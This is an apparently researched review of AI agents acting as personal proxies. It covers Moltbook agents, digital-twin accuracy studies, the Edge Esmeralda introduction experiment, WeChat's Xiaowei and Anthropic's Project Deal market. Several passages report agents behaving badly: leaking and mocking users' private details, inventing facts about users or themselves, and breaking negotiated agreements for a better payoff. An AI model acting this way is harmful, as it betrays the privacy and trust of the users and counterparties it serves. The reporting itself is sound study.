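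Luo and colleagues argue that forums of such agents preserve their users' variety instead of producing uniform text. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, found that Moltbook agents resemble one another much more than Reddit users do. Both findings can be true if the agents all write almost alike and the small differences between them partly reflect differences between their users. For example, on a mood scale from −1 to 1, the agents' posts averaged 0.447 and their users' tweets 0.129. So a gloomy user's agent may be gloomier than other agents but still far more cheerful than its user.

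An agent can resemble its user and still post things the user disagrees with. For example, a user who tweets that Bitcoin is a fraud and an agent that promotes Bitcoin would match on the crypto score. Luo and colleagues did not ask any users to read their agents' posts, so the study cannot show whether users agreed with the posts or would have wanted them published.

### What the agents revealed about their users

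Some users would probably have objected. Luo and colleagues had a language model check every post for personal information about the agent's user, ignoring anything already in the agent's bio. Counting only cases the model marked as certain, 3,685 agents (34.6%) had disclosed something at least once. Two of the researchers checked a sample of these posts and agreed with the model 88% of the time.

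Most of the disclosures were fairly mild. About 27% of all agents mentioned their user's work, 12% a location, 4% their user's finances and 1% their user's health. But a few were startling. One agent reported that courts had seized its user's bank accounts, and another described its user's severe haemophilia and withdrawal from medication.

Luo and colleagues doubt that users intended all these disclosures, because 47% of the disclosing posts took a negative or mocking tone towards the user. However, the private instructions that could settle the question are not visible. It is also unclear how much of the information was true, since language models can invent a plausible user and the researchers did not confirm the details with anyone.

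Agents that resembled their users more were also slightly more likely to disclose something. Each standard deviation of overall resemblance was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of disclosure, or 3.4 points among users with a full ten tweets. Both may come from the agent's memory, which contains the user's troubles as well as the interests the agent writes about.

### How well can a model predict one person's answers?

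Research on digital twins tests fidelity more directly, because the researchers know what each person answered. In the best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, the study's well-known 85% figure means that the twins were 85% as accurate at matching people's answers as the people themselves were when asked again two weeks later. Because people did not always repeat their own answers, the twins agreed with them less than 85% of the time.

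Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Twins that knew only demographic facts such as age and gender matched people's answers 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% from giving everyone the most common answer. Twins given the interview matched 69.4% of the time, and those also given survey answers matched 72.8% of the time. The best twins therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency.

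The Twin-2K-500 studies are less encouraging. Toubia and colleagues first reported a similar success, with twins that were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then reported 19 new studies with the same people. Twins given a person's answers to more than 500 questions scored 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for twins given only demographics and 73.4% for a model given no information about the person.

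*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how the same twins could seem both good and poor. Both studies gave credit for near misses, and people's answers to most questions cluster around an average, so a model can score well by guessing the average for everyone. Ahn and colleagues tested a predictor that did this, using only other participants' answers.

| Questions | Same prediction for everyone | Digital twin | The same people, asked again |
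|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, exact matches | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Original Twin-2K-500 tasks, with credit for near misses | 75.6% | 72.7% | 81.6% |
| New studies with the same people, with credit for near misses | 76.9% | 75.8% | not measured |

The average answer beat the twins on both sets of Twin-2K-500 questions. The comparison slightly favors the average, because the twins were not given other people's answers to the questions. But a proxy is only worth having if it captures what is particular to its user, which an average does not do.

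To measure that part alone, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. Participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences from passing ones. About 61% of the variation in people's differences from the average was stable. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 55 were specific to the person and the question, like Ruth's choice to keep Tuesday evenings free.

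The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of it. So the information exists and is fairly stable, but a general description of a person mostly doesn't supply it. Training the models on human answers did not help either. In the new studies, it made the twins' answers vary almost as widely as people's do, but the trained twins were worse at predicting which person would give which answer, so varied answers don't prove that twins accurately represent individuals.

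Park and colleagues probably got better results than these largely because their questions covered different subjects. Ahn and colleagues found that twins did far better on questions about people's support for policies than on other questions. Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, which asks about politics, religion and family, and a two-hour life interview is likely to touch on those subjects. They also used a newer model. The Twin-2K-500 results come from models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so they may understate what current models can do. However, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that newer models and richer information improve only some aspects of performance, and that twins are still of little use for identifying which individuals differ from the average.

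Park and colleagues' twins also failed at predicting economic decisions, which matter for proxies that trade. In games where people divided or risked real money, the interviews and surveys did not improve prediction. The twins behaved more rationally than people do. A proxy may therefore predict its user's political views quite well and still misjudge how generous the user would be to a stranger.

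Accuracy also varies between people. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In a vote by proxy, those people would have more reliable representatives, which could cause one-sided errors like those in the example with 101 voters.

The lesson for designers is that a proxy should ask its user about the matter at hand. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that fits this. On the deliberation site Habermolt, the opinions agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing users on the topic. But as with Ruth's dinner, a proxy cannot ask about everything.

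### Letting users check the profile

Another approach is to show users the profile their proxy uses and let them correct it. ASPECT, the profiling system by Shang and colleagues, takes a standard questionnaire on communication style and searches the records for two to five examples of each trait. It then scores statements such as "I always have a lot to say" from 1 to 5. The user can open any score and read the conversation behind it.

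Twenty people at one organisation compared these scores with their self-ratings. The profiles matched the self-ratings moderately well but tended to overrate people on socially desirable traits. Participants then ranked three replies to each of ten imagined work situations without knowing how the system had produced them. Overall, they preferred replies based on the ASPECT profile to those based on their self-ratings or on no personal information, though this varied a good deal between people and situations. The ASPECT replies also drew on real examples from the person's conversations, which may explain the preference better than the scores do.

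Reading the evidence helped participants find mistakes, but it also led some to change how they rated themselves. Perhaps the transcripts reminded them of things they had forgotten. But the transcripts are a partial record, and when ASPECT finds no examples of a behaviour, it scores that behaviour as absent. Someone who comforts colleagues in unrecorded conversations could seem cold in the profile, and might come to accept that description. If people adjust their self-image to fit the profile, their agreement is weaker evidence that the profile was right.

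In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK each helped design an agent to represent them on home energy use. A language model first wrote a description of each person from a survey about their values, personality and home. In an online interview planned for an hour, the participant corrected the description, tried out the agent and refined it. Afterwards the participant and the agent separately answered questions about the same five situations, such as when to charge an electric car.

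Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when agents and people answered questions separately, they agreed on some and disagreed on others, and the agents' answers were more decisive, more abstract and much more alike than the people's. Fell argues that taking part can work as an "overtrust engine", because people trust an agent they have shaped and do not see its errors.

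Fell also separates acting for someone, where success means that the person feels well served, from standing in as someone, where success means matching what the person would say or do. A personal proxy does both, and a user can be satisfied with a proxy that matches them poorly. This is especially easy to overlook with energy, where people may have no settled view and so can hardly tell whether an agent is reporting their preference or supplying one. One participant, for example, could not understand tariffs and was happy to let AI find the best one.

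The study was small and had no comparison group of people whose agents were designed without them, so it cannot show that taking part in the design caused the excess trust. The risk still matters, because users may also fail to notice when proxies that bargain for them represent them less well. At the start, Fell's participants all wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission, and some expected to give it more freedom as it earned their trust. If that trust comes from an enjoyable hour of design work, they may give the agent more freedom before it has shown that it can predict them. An easy precaution, based on Fell's final survey, is to have users answer a few new questions themselves before they see the proxy's answers.

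## Can proxies introduce people and carry messages between friends?

Introducing people is a fairly low-risk job for a proxy, because both people still have to agree before anything happens. A bad suggestion usually just takes each of them a minute to read. Proxies might also work better than an ordinary search, since people keep many wishes to themselves, such as wanting a business partner or a new friend. A proxy could raise these with other proxies without announcing them to everyone.

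The organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Healdsburg, California, tried this in June 2026. *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026) is their own account. Any resident staying more than a day could claim a personal agent, and there were 239 agents by 27 June. Probably fewer than half the residents had one, as Edge Esmeralda (2026) had expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 there at any one time. The organisers planned to use OpenClaw but mostly supplied Hermes, a similar open-source agent, which residents messaged through Telegram.

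Residents sent the agents 4,866 messages over the month, about 20 per agent, and at first most were practical questions such as where dinner was. The agents therefore knew little about the people they spoke for. Residents had also given only limited answers to the setup questions, so in the second week the organisers encouraged them to have their usual chatbot write down what it knew about them, edit the result and give it to their village agent. This was a sensible shortcut, though a chatbot that someone uses mostly for work will describe them rather differently from how they are socially.

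### From a wish to an introduction

A company called Index Network ran the matching. Its documentation from April, Index Network's *Discovery Protocol*, and the organisers' material describe roughly this procedure:

1. **A resident states a wish.** The organisers' onboarding slides, Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), suggested the form "I'm building X and looking for Y". The agent was supposed to ask before sharing the wish with the village, where it then stood as an open request.
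2. **The software looks for candidates.** A language model writes imaginary descriptions of people who would suit the request, and the software searches for real profiles and wishes with a similar meaning. It then scores the candidates on matters such as trust and timing.
3. **Two agents debate the match.** One proposes it and the other responds. Either can ask a question, demand evidence for a claim, offer a better reason to meet, or refuse. The match goes forward only if both agree.
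4. **Each person receives a suggestion.** The software writes a separate explanation for each of them, intended to show why the other person is relevant without revealing that person's raw private data.
5. **Both people decide.** If both accept, they start chatting.

Of 11,593 debate sessions, 82% ended within two exchanges, and the median session that led to an accepted connection lasted 4.9 seconds. The median time from the software finding a match to the second person accepting it was 20 hours. About twenty residents wrote explicit policies for how their agents should negotiate, though nobody had suggested it.

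It is unclear how much each resident's own agent took part. Index Network lists the negotiating agents as components of its server software, and the sessions ran on its platform. An agent arguing for a resident may therefore have known only what Index Network stored about that person, not the rest of what the resident had said on Telegram.

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
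| Wishes that residents gave their agents | 505 | |
| Possible connections | 9,688 | about 19 per wish |
| Connections suggested to people | 572 | 5.9% |
| Suggestions that both people accepted | 147 | 25.7% |

The search for candidates seems to have been very loose. If each of the 9,688 connections were a different pair, they would cover about a third of the 28,441 possible pairs among the 239 people with agents, although the same pair may have come up under several wishes. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that about 35 wishes concerned dating and produced about 670 possible matches. One resident wanted someone single who read philosophy of mind, went climbing at weekends and was serious about starting a family in the next few years. Few people in any village fit that description, yet dating requests averaged 19 candidates each, the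 same as requests in general. Perhaps the search returned a similar number of names whatever the request. These residents had asked for help, whereas on the site MoltMatch agents set up dating profiles for people who had not asked for them.

The later steps did most of the selecting, and users could see very little of it. More than 9,000 possible connections never reached anyone. If Ruth's agent rejects someone she would have liked, she never hears about it and cannot correct the agent. The organisers could have estimated how often this happened by showing residents a random sample of the rejected matches alongside the approved ones.

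### What an acceptance shows

The 25.7% acceptance rate counts only suggestions that both people accepted. If the two decided independently and were equally willing, each accepted about 51% of the time, because 0.51 × 0.51 is about 0.26. Residents therefore found a good share of the suggestions worth following up, or at least worth a polite reply.

The figure is also easy to exaggerate. Kosters and colleagues count a suggestion as accepted when the two people started chatting. The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's article reports 147 in-person meetings, but nobody recorded any. The 147 chats also involved fewer than 294 different people, since there were only 239 agents, and a few sociable residents may account for many of the chats.

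There was also no comparison group, which is a serious problem in a place people visit to meet each other. Some of the 147 pairs would have started chatting anyway, over dinner or after a talk. Suppose Index Network had held back a random half of its suggestions, and 20% of those pairs had started chatting by the end of the month anyway. The introductions would then account for about six new conversations per hundred suggestions, rather than 26.

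The acceptance rate also doesn't show that the agents chose well. Each person read an explanation of why the other was worth meeting, and language models are good at writing such explanations. People might have accepted a random resident nearly as often if the introduction were equally well written. Index Network classified 67% of the connections residents sought as crossing backgrounds or social circles, but that is weak evidence of whom they ended up talking to.

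Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda predicted that residents with active agents would make more new acquaintances than residents with dormant ones, and said the harder question was whether these connections would become anything "beyond a polite exchange". The July report answers neither point. Comparing the two groups would have been hard to interpret anyway, because outgoing people probably talk more to both their agents and their neighbours. Kosters and colleagues list the usefulness of the resulting relationships as a question for their next experiment.

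The stories are more encouraging than the statistics. Vendrov overheard one resident tell another, "Hey, my Hermes said I should talk to you." One suggestion brought together two people with the same very obscure hobby. Another resident told their agent they would love a trip to the coast, an hour's drive away, and the agent mentioned it to other residents' agents. Someone who heard about it from their own agent then created a group for the trip. Proxies may help most with vague wishes like this, which many people have but never get round to posting. Other wishes were more mundane, such as selling a spare bottle of milk or finding a home for an 85-pound dog. About 4% touched on sensitive subjects such as grief or identity, for which Index Network offered an incognito mode.

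Introductions also take up other people's time. In the opening week, residents had more promising conversations than they could fit in, and after one talk four or five people messaged Vendrov asking to meet. Arranging the meetings became a chore. A proxy that finds its user another interesting person to meet helps its user, but it also gives that person another request to deal with, and that person's proxy may be doing the same to someone else. Index Network concluded that it would have to deal with this abundance of opportunities. It could limit the number of suggestions each person gets, but then the choice of which ones to drop would matter even more.

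### Would a conversation between proxies predict a friendship?

Two agents can find out in a 4.9-second debate that their users both want to start a housing cooperative, but this doesn't show whether the users will enjoy each other's company. The debate adds no new facts about either person, since everything the agents exchange comes from text they already have. If Ruth's profile doesn't mention that she dislikes being interrupted, her proxy can't discover it by talking to Owen's. The conversation may even hide the problem, because two copies of a language model are likely to be polite to each other whoever they represent.

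The digital twins that Ahn and colleagues tested captured little of what was distinctive about each person, and liking someone probably depends a good deal on what is distinctive about them. But an introduction doesn't require an accurate prediction. If proxies raised the chance of a good meeting from one in twenty to one in five, many people would be pleased with the service, even though four out of five meetings would still disappoint.

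A fair test would have pairs of strangers meet regardless of what their proxies concluded, then rate each other in private. Researchers could check whether the proxies' verdicts predicted the ratings better than two simpler methods. One is a single model that reads both profiles and gives a score, which would show whether the debate improves the prediction. The other is each person's general popularity. Some people get on with nearly everyone, so a matching service could look accurate just by recommending them to every user. The village data cannot support this comparison because it includes outcomes only for pairs the agents had already approved.

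### The agents' forum and its charter

One resident built Agent Commons, a public forum for the village's agents. Agents published 469 posts there, introducing themselves, replying to one another and working on a "living constitution", a charter they kept revising. 虎嗅网 says the charter set out rules for the agents and how they should work together, and describes the drafting as spontaneous. As on Moltbook, that is hard to judge without knowing what each user had told their agent to do.

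On 13 June an agent called FollowtheFlowers replied to another agent's proposal for working together. Another agent, Agent Plaza 03, then joined in, apparently as a separate participant, but according to the records both replies came from one account. The reason may be innocent, such as a resident trying out two characters. It is still a weakness for a group drafting common rules, because agreement between two agents looks like support from two residents.

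Five days later an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's discussions and distributing them automatically to earn money. Each package would include the discussion, its main points and the people involved. Other agents objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a production line, and the argument went on for several rounds. Their objections are mildly reassuring, but they cannot stop an agent from copying public posts. The residents whose lives and projects appeared in those posts had the most reason to object, and they may not have been reading the forum.

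The most serious problem for introductions is that agents make things up about their users. One early tester praised the setup but wrote, "It hallucinated an interesting summary about me though." Agents also credited users with ideas they had never had. The onboarding slides told residents to supply a full name and a link, because there are "a lot of Steves in the world" and an agent can easily research the wrong one. If the tester hadn't checked the summary, other agents could have used it to judge matches, and people could have agreed to meet the tester on the basis of a false description. Kosters and colleagues conclude that people need to see what information an agent has about them, where it came from and how to correct it.

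### When one friend's assistant contacts another's

Friends can correct this sort of mistake more easily because they already know each other. In September 2026, Tencent began testing "Xiaowei AI Social" in WeChat, its messaging app with more than 1.4 billion monthly users. Xiaowei is an assistant built into the app that can send messages or order a coffee, and a small group of testers had been able to use it since June. The new feature lets one person's Xiaowei contact a friend's. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature* (2026) lists arranging a meal, coordinating schedules and checking whether a friend might be interested in something as possible uses.

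The user tells Xiaowei what they want, and Xiaowei approaches the friend's assistant, according to *新功能！微信内测“小微AI社交”，AI替你找好友聊天、约饭* (黄, 2026), a report for China's National Business Daily. The friend has to confirm before the two assistants talk. The assistants then exchange information, ask their users whenever something needs a decision, and report back the result.

Asking the friend first does protect the third party. Owen would at least know that software was about to discuss his week, and Ruth would keep the final say over whether to accept a dinner. But the assistants would still have to guess whether her blank Tuesday is really free and whether to mention her hospital appointment, unless Xiaowei treated these as decisions too. 黄 also found that the exchange stays inside Xiaowei and does not appear in the two friends' ordinary chat, so Ruth could not check what she had agreed to by scrolling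 back through her messages with Owen.

The early version did much less than this description suggests. 字母榜's *低价值社交，请联系我的秘……agent* (2026), a hands-on test by a Chinese technology publication, found that the assistants could exchange only text, with one friend at a time. A user could have Xiaowei read an article and send a summary to a friend's assistant, which remembered its earlier offer to look at an article. But when the friend wanted to send a spreadsheet, the assistants could only remind their users about it. Xiaowei also would not send scheduled messages to other assistants. 字母榜 compares the service to an old pager system, in which an operator took a message and the recipient rang back later. Such a service is useful for errands, but friends may be less pleased with a birthday greeting written by an assistant.

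Tencent seems to have been cautious on purpose. 虎嗅网's *微信，静悄悄地AI化* (2026) reports that, in testing, Xiaowei stopped at the payment page when ordering and left the user to publish posts it had helped write. Payments and personal statements are hard to take back. Promises to friends are too, which is a good reason for an agent to ask the user before making one.

In September, Tencent's customer service told the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面新闻) that Xiaowei was available only in a small test and that others should watch for later versions (*微信内测AI社交*, 2026). TechNode reported on 8 September that Tencent had announced no scope or date for releasing the social feature, and on 18 October Huxiu (虎嗅网) was still describing how Xiaowei behaved in testing. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call in August that in the longer term every user, merchant and mini-program (a small app inside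 WeChat) would have an agent, and that these agents would communicate and complete transactions with one another.

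## Does a more capable proxy get its user a better deal?

When a proxy trades, its mistakes cost its user money, so they are easier to measure than the harm from a bad introduction. But a bad result can have different causes. Suppose Ruth's proxy sells her old desk to Owen's proxy, and she is unhappy because she receives only $40. Her proxy may have bargained weakly when Owen would have paid $60. It may have misunderstood her wishes, and she would rather have given the desk to her niece. Or perhaps the two proxies agreed on $60 and Owen's then paid only $40.

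A more capable model should bargain better. It can't know about personal details, such as a niece, unless someone mentions them, and it may or may not be better at keeping agreements. Most experiments on trading agents measure bargaining, usually with invented users.

### An office market run by proxies

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let its AI model, Claude, sell their belongings and buy other people's. Each employee had a $100 budget, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their proxy should negotiate. The answers shaped the proxy's system prompt.

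The proxies traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn a proxy could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Users could not step in, and the proxies never asked them to approve anything.

Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every proxy used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each user had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The users did not know that the models differed. In the one real market, which was all-Opus, proxies made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and people later met to exchange the goods.

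The mixed markets allow a fair comparison because the weaker model was assigned at random. The p-value in this table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
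| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are about a fifth of the median price of $12. In the real market, the average user took part in 5.4 deals, so losing about $2.50 on each would have cost them around $14. The true effect may be smaller, because the proxies chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

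The price gap in a single sale could be large. The seller's Opus proxy suggested about $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's proxy offered $55, and they settled on $65. When Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several bidders pushed the price up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. The difference in asking prices made up $20 of the $30 gap.

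The buyer paid the extra $27 that the seller got for the bike, so better bargaining moved money between colleagues without making them richer as a group. Extra deals could benefit both sides, but it isn't clear that Opus created any. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The real market, where every proxy used Opus, had slightly fewer deals than the other three, which averaged 199. In two of those three, about half the proxies used Haiku. Some of the additional deals that Opus users made may therefore have been deals that Haiku users lost.

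The conditions were also unusually easy. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money from their employer, and nobody was trying to cheat them. The gap could be wider in an ordinary market, where a professional dealer would have more reason to exploit a weak proxy. But the sample was small, at 69 people, and second-hand goods have no standard price. The gap might be narrower for something like a new phone, whose price any model can look up.

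### Why users with the weaker model did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and either end meant unfair to one side. Deals by Opus proxies averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku proxies averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

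These participants could see what they had missed, because they saw the results of all four markets before they ranked them. A real customer would have much less information, since a user whose bike sells for $38 doesn't normally learn that it could have sold for $65.

A likelier reason is that the results differed in much more than price. A user might get a book they had wanted for years in one market and a slightly cheaper lamp in another. Most people would prefer the book and could easily overlook a few dollars saved on each deal, which may not matter much to them anyway.

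The measurements were also not very sensitive. If the ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku users who paid too much and those who sold too cheaply would have pulled the average in opposite directions, leaving it near 4. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The results are consistent with users noticing nothing, but also with a modest preference for the better model that the survey was too small to detect.

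### How much do the user's instructions matter?

One user told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Claude identified from the interviews which users had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. Those that did sell fetched about $6 more, but these users had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less either.

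The proxies did respond to their instructions. An employee called Rowan asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his proxy tipped its hat and wiped away tears through entire negotiations. Asking for toughness may change how a proxy talks more than what it offers.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about what matters. Their participants wrote one "strategic playbook" for an AI agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide if they reached a deal and nothing if they didn't. Participants earned a bonus based on how much their agents captured, and they could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them.

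The participants' characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in results, and the content of their instructions explained 63%. Using better models made "not much of a difference". *Agentic Interactions* also reports that the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. The agents on Moltbook tended to behave alike, so this much variation among agents built on the same model may be surprising.

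Two differences in design help reconcile the experiments. In Project Deal, the instructions came from a short interview, and the analysis compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with people who hadn't. The Camry participants could go well beyond a general request to bargain hard, because they could work out a whole strategy, including an opening price and when to give ground, and see how it performed. The Camry sale also gave a more capable model less to do, since there was one car, a known range of prices and no need to find a buyer. In the office market, proxies had to spot opportunities among hundreds of items.

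Toughness may not be the best strategy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to get better outcomes, though dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of what was available.

### Weak bargaining

Companies train AI assistants to be open, agreeable and eager for consensus, traits that don't suit a negotiator. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models may reveal private information and often abandon a contested position after limited resistance. Rowan's cowboy agent also gave away useful information when it advertised for a bike and said it had up to $100 for the right one. Everyone already knew that each user had $100, but sellers learned from the ad that Rowan might spend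 all of it on a bike.

Hua and colleagues tried to train these habits out of a small model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays a game many times and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. There were six games, including price haggling, dividing camping supplies, agreeing a job contract and finding a time for a meeting. In the two price games, a buyer's score is:

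score = (highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

In the game Marketplace, the buyer's score is their share of the gap between the most they would pay and the least the seller would accept. If those prices are $100 and $60, a deal at $70 gives the buyer $30 of the $40 gap, a score of 0.75. The buyer scores 0 if there is no deal.

Reinforcement learning alone did not work well for the price games. The untrained model opened below its target price only 3% of the time, so there were very few low opening offers to reward. The researchers first had it imitate example negotiations. After training, 78% of its opening offers were below the target.

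| Model | Marketplace | Arranging a meeting | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 0.174 | 0.301 | 0.389 |
| Small model, a separate version trained for each game | 0.838 | 0.540 | 0.619 |
| Small model, one version trained on all six | 0.803 | 0.742 | 0.627 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.727 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.702 | 0.708 |

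A more capable model is not always a better bargainer. GPT-5.2 did no better on average than the older GPT-4.1, and a much smaller model matched both after training. But GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead of them all in Marketplace, where it took nearly everything the seller could give up. Training for one kind of bargaining can also make a model worse at another. When the small model was trained only to arrange meetings, its score fell from 0.318 to 0.167 in the other price game, which is based on Craigslist listings.

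Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated haggling over real cars, electronics and houses, with nine models taking turns as buyer and seller. Stronger models generally got better prices in both roles, as in Project Deal, but the seller's model mattered much more. With the weakest model, GPT-3.5, as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. This may be because only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price, which gave it more information to use. In Project Deal, a stronger model helped buyers and sellers about equally.

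Buyers' agents also settled too early when they had large budgets. All were told to get the lowest possible price, but those with smaller budgets won significantly larger discounts on the same products. A user might therefore do better to give a proxy a modest limit than to tell it the most they could afford, though too low a limit will lose some purchases.

A proxy can also get its user a worse deal by failing to shop around. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft. Agents for invented customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Some models came close to the best possible result when the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, but the agents did worse when they had to search for themselves.

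Bansal and colleagues found that customers benefited less when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. The total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but got no better results.

The agents' main weakness was that they usually took the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait to compare offers. A simple rule might also help, such as requiring a proxy to wait for three offers before it can pay.

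### A poor picture of the user's wishes

When one participant in Project Deal collected his purchases, he found that his proxy had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. This happened in the real market, where every proxy used Opus, the stronger model. Opus had matched his taste exactly but had no information about what he already owned, so better bargaining would only have lowered the price of the duplicate.

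Errors like this can easily cost more than weak haggling. Bansal and colleagues calculated a customer's benefit from an order as:

U = V × F − P

V is what the right order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price paid. Suppose a meal costs $20 on average, so V is $40. An agent that pays the average price leaves its customer $20 better off, and haggling the price down to $18 adds $2. But if the customer needed outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, paying $20 leaves the customer $20 worse off. The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates this loss, since most people would still eat the meal, but a snowboard that someone already has is fairly close to worthless to them.

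Scores in these simulations measure how well a model pursues a goal the researchers gave it, so they are weak evidence of how often proxies misunderstand people. Customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace received a description of everything the customer needed. In the meeting game, the agent received a value for every time slot, whereas Ruth's proxy has no such values for her Tuesday evenings.

They also assume that the user wants as much as possible from the other side. That would suit the employee who asked for lowball offers, but the one who hoped to be "thought of as nice" said he wanted to help colleagues explore new hobbies. If his proxy had squeezed another $5 out of each of them, that would have counted as a better result in Project Deal, though he might not have seen it that way. To serve him well, a proxy has to know when to stop bargaining, which it can learn only from him.

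Proxies may also invent things to fill gaps in their knowledge. While two proxies were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one proxy apologised for replying slowly and said it had been moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person chatting online. The outing went ahead happily, but in a sale, an invented detail about an item's condition could leave the user with an angry buyer.

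### Broken agreements

Even when two proxies bargain well and understand their users, they still have to do what they agreed. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested this with a game in which two agents share a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that need particular amounts. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then place their orders separately. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. Each pair plays four rounds.

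The researchers used only puzzles that every model could solve alone when it had all the information. In the most competitive puzzles, pairs that could communicate earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18.0% for pairs that couldn't. But 15.7% of all rounds ended with the agents ordering too much, often after they had apparently agreed on who would take what.

The saved reasoning shows two ways this happened. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then planned its order from scratch as if the conversation had never happened. At other times it got agreement to its own plan, then noticed an option that paid it more and took that instead. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents ordered too much. These figures are rough, because the model's judgments matched those of human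 reviewers only moderately. Forgetting is also hard to distinguish from cheating, and the partner loses out in both cases.

In an extra test, Yao and colleagues showed both agents each other's projects from the start. This nearly eliminated misunderstandings, but the share of rounds with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. Agents also became more likely to stick with an early plan that both could have improved on.

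The study used mid-range models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, so it can't show whether the strongest models keep their promises more reliably. It found that a user's result also depends on the other side's model. In the most competitive puzzles, Sonnet paired with GPT-5 mini did better than either model paired with itself.

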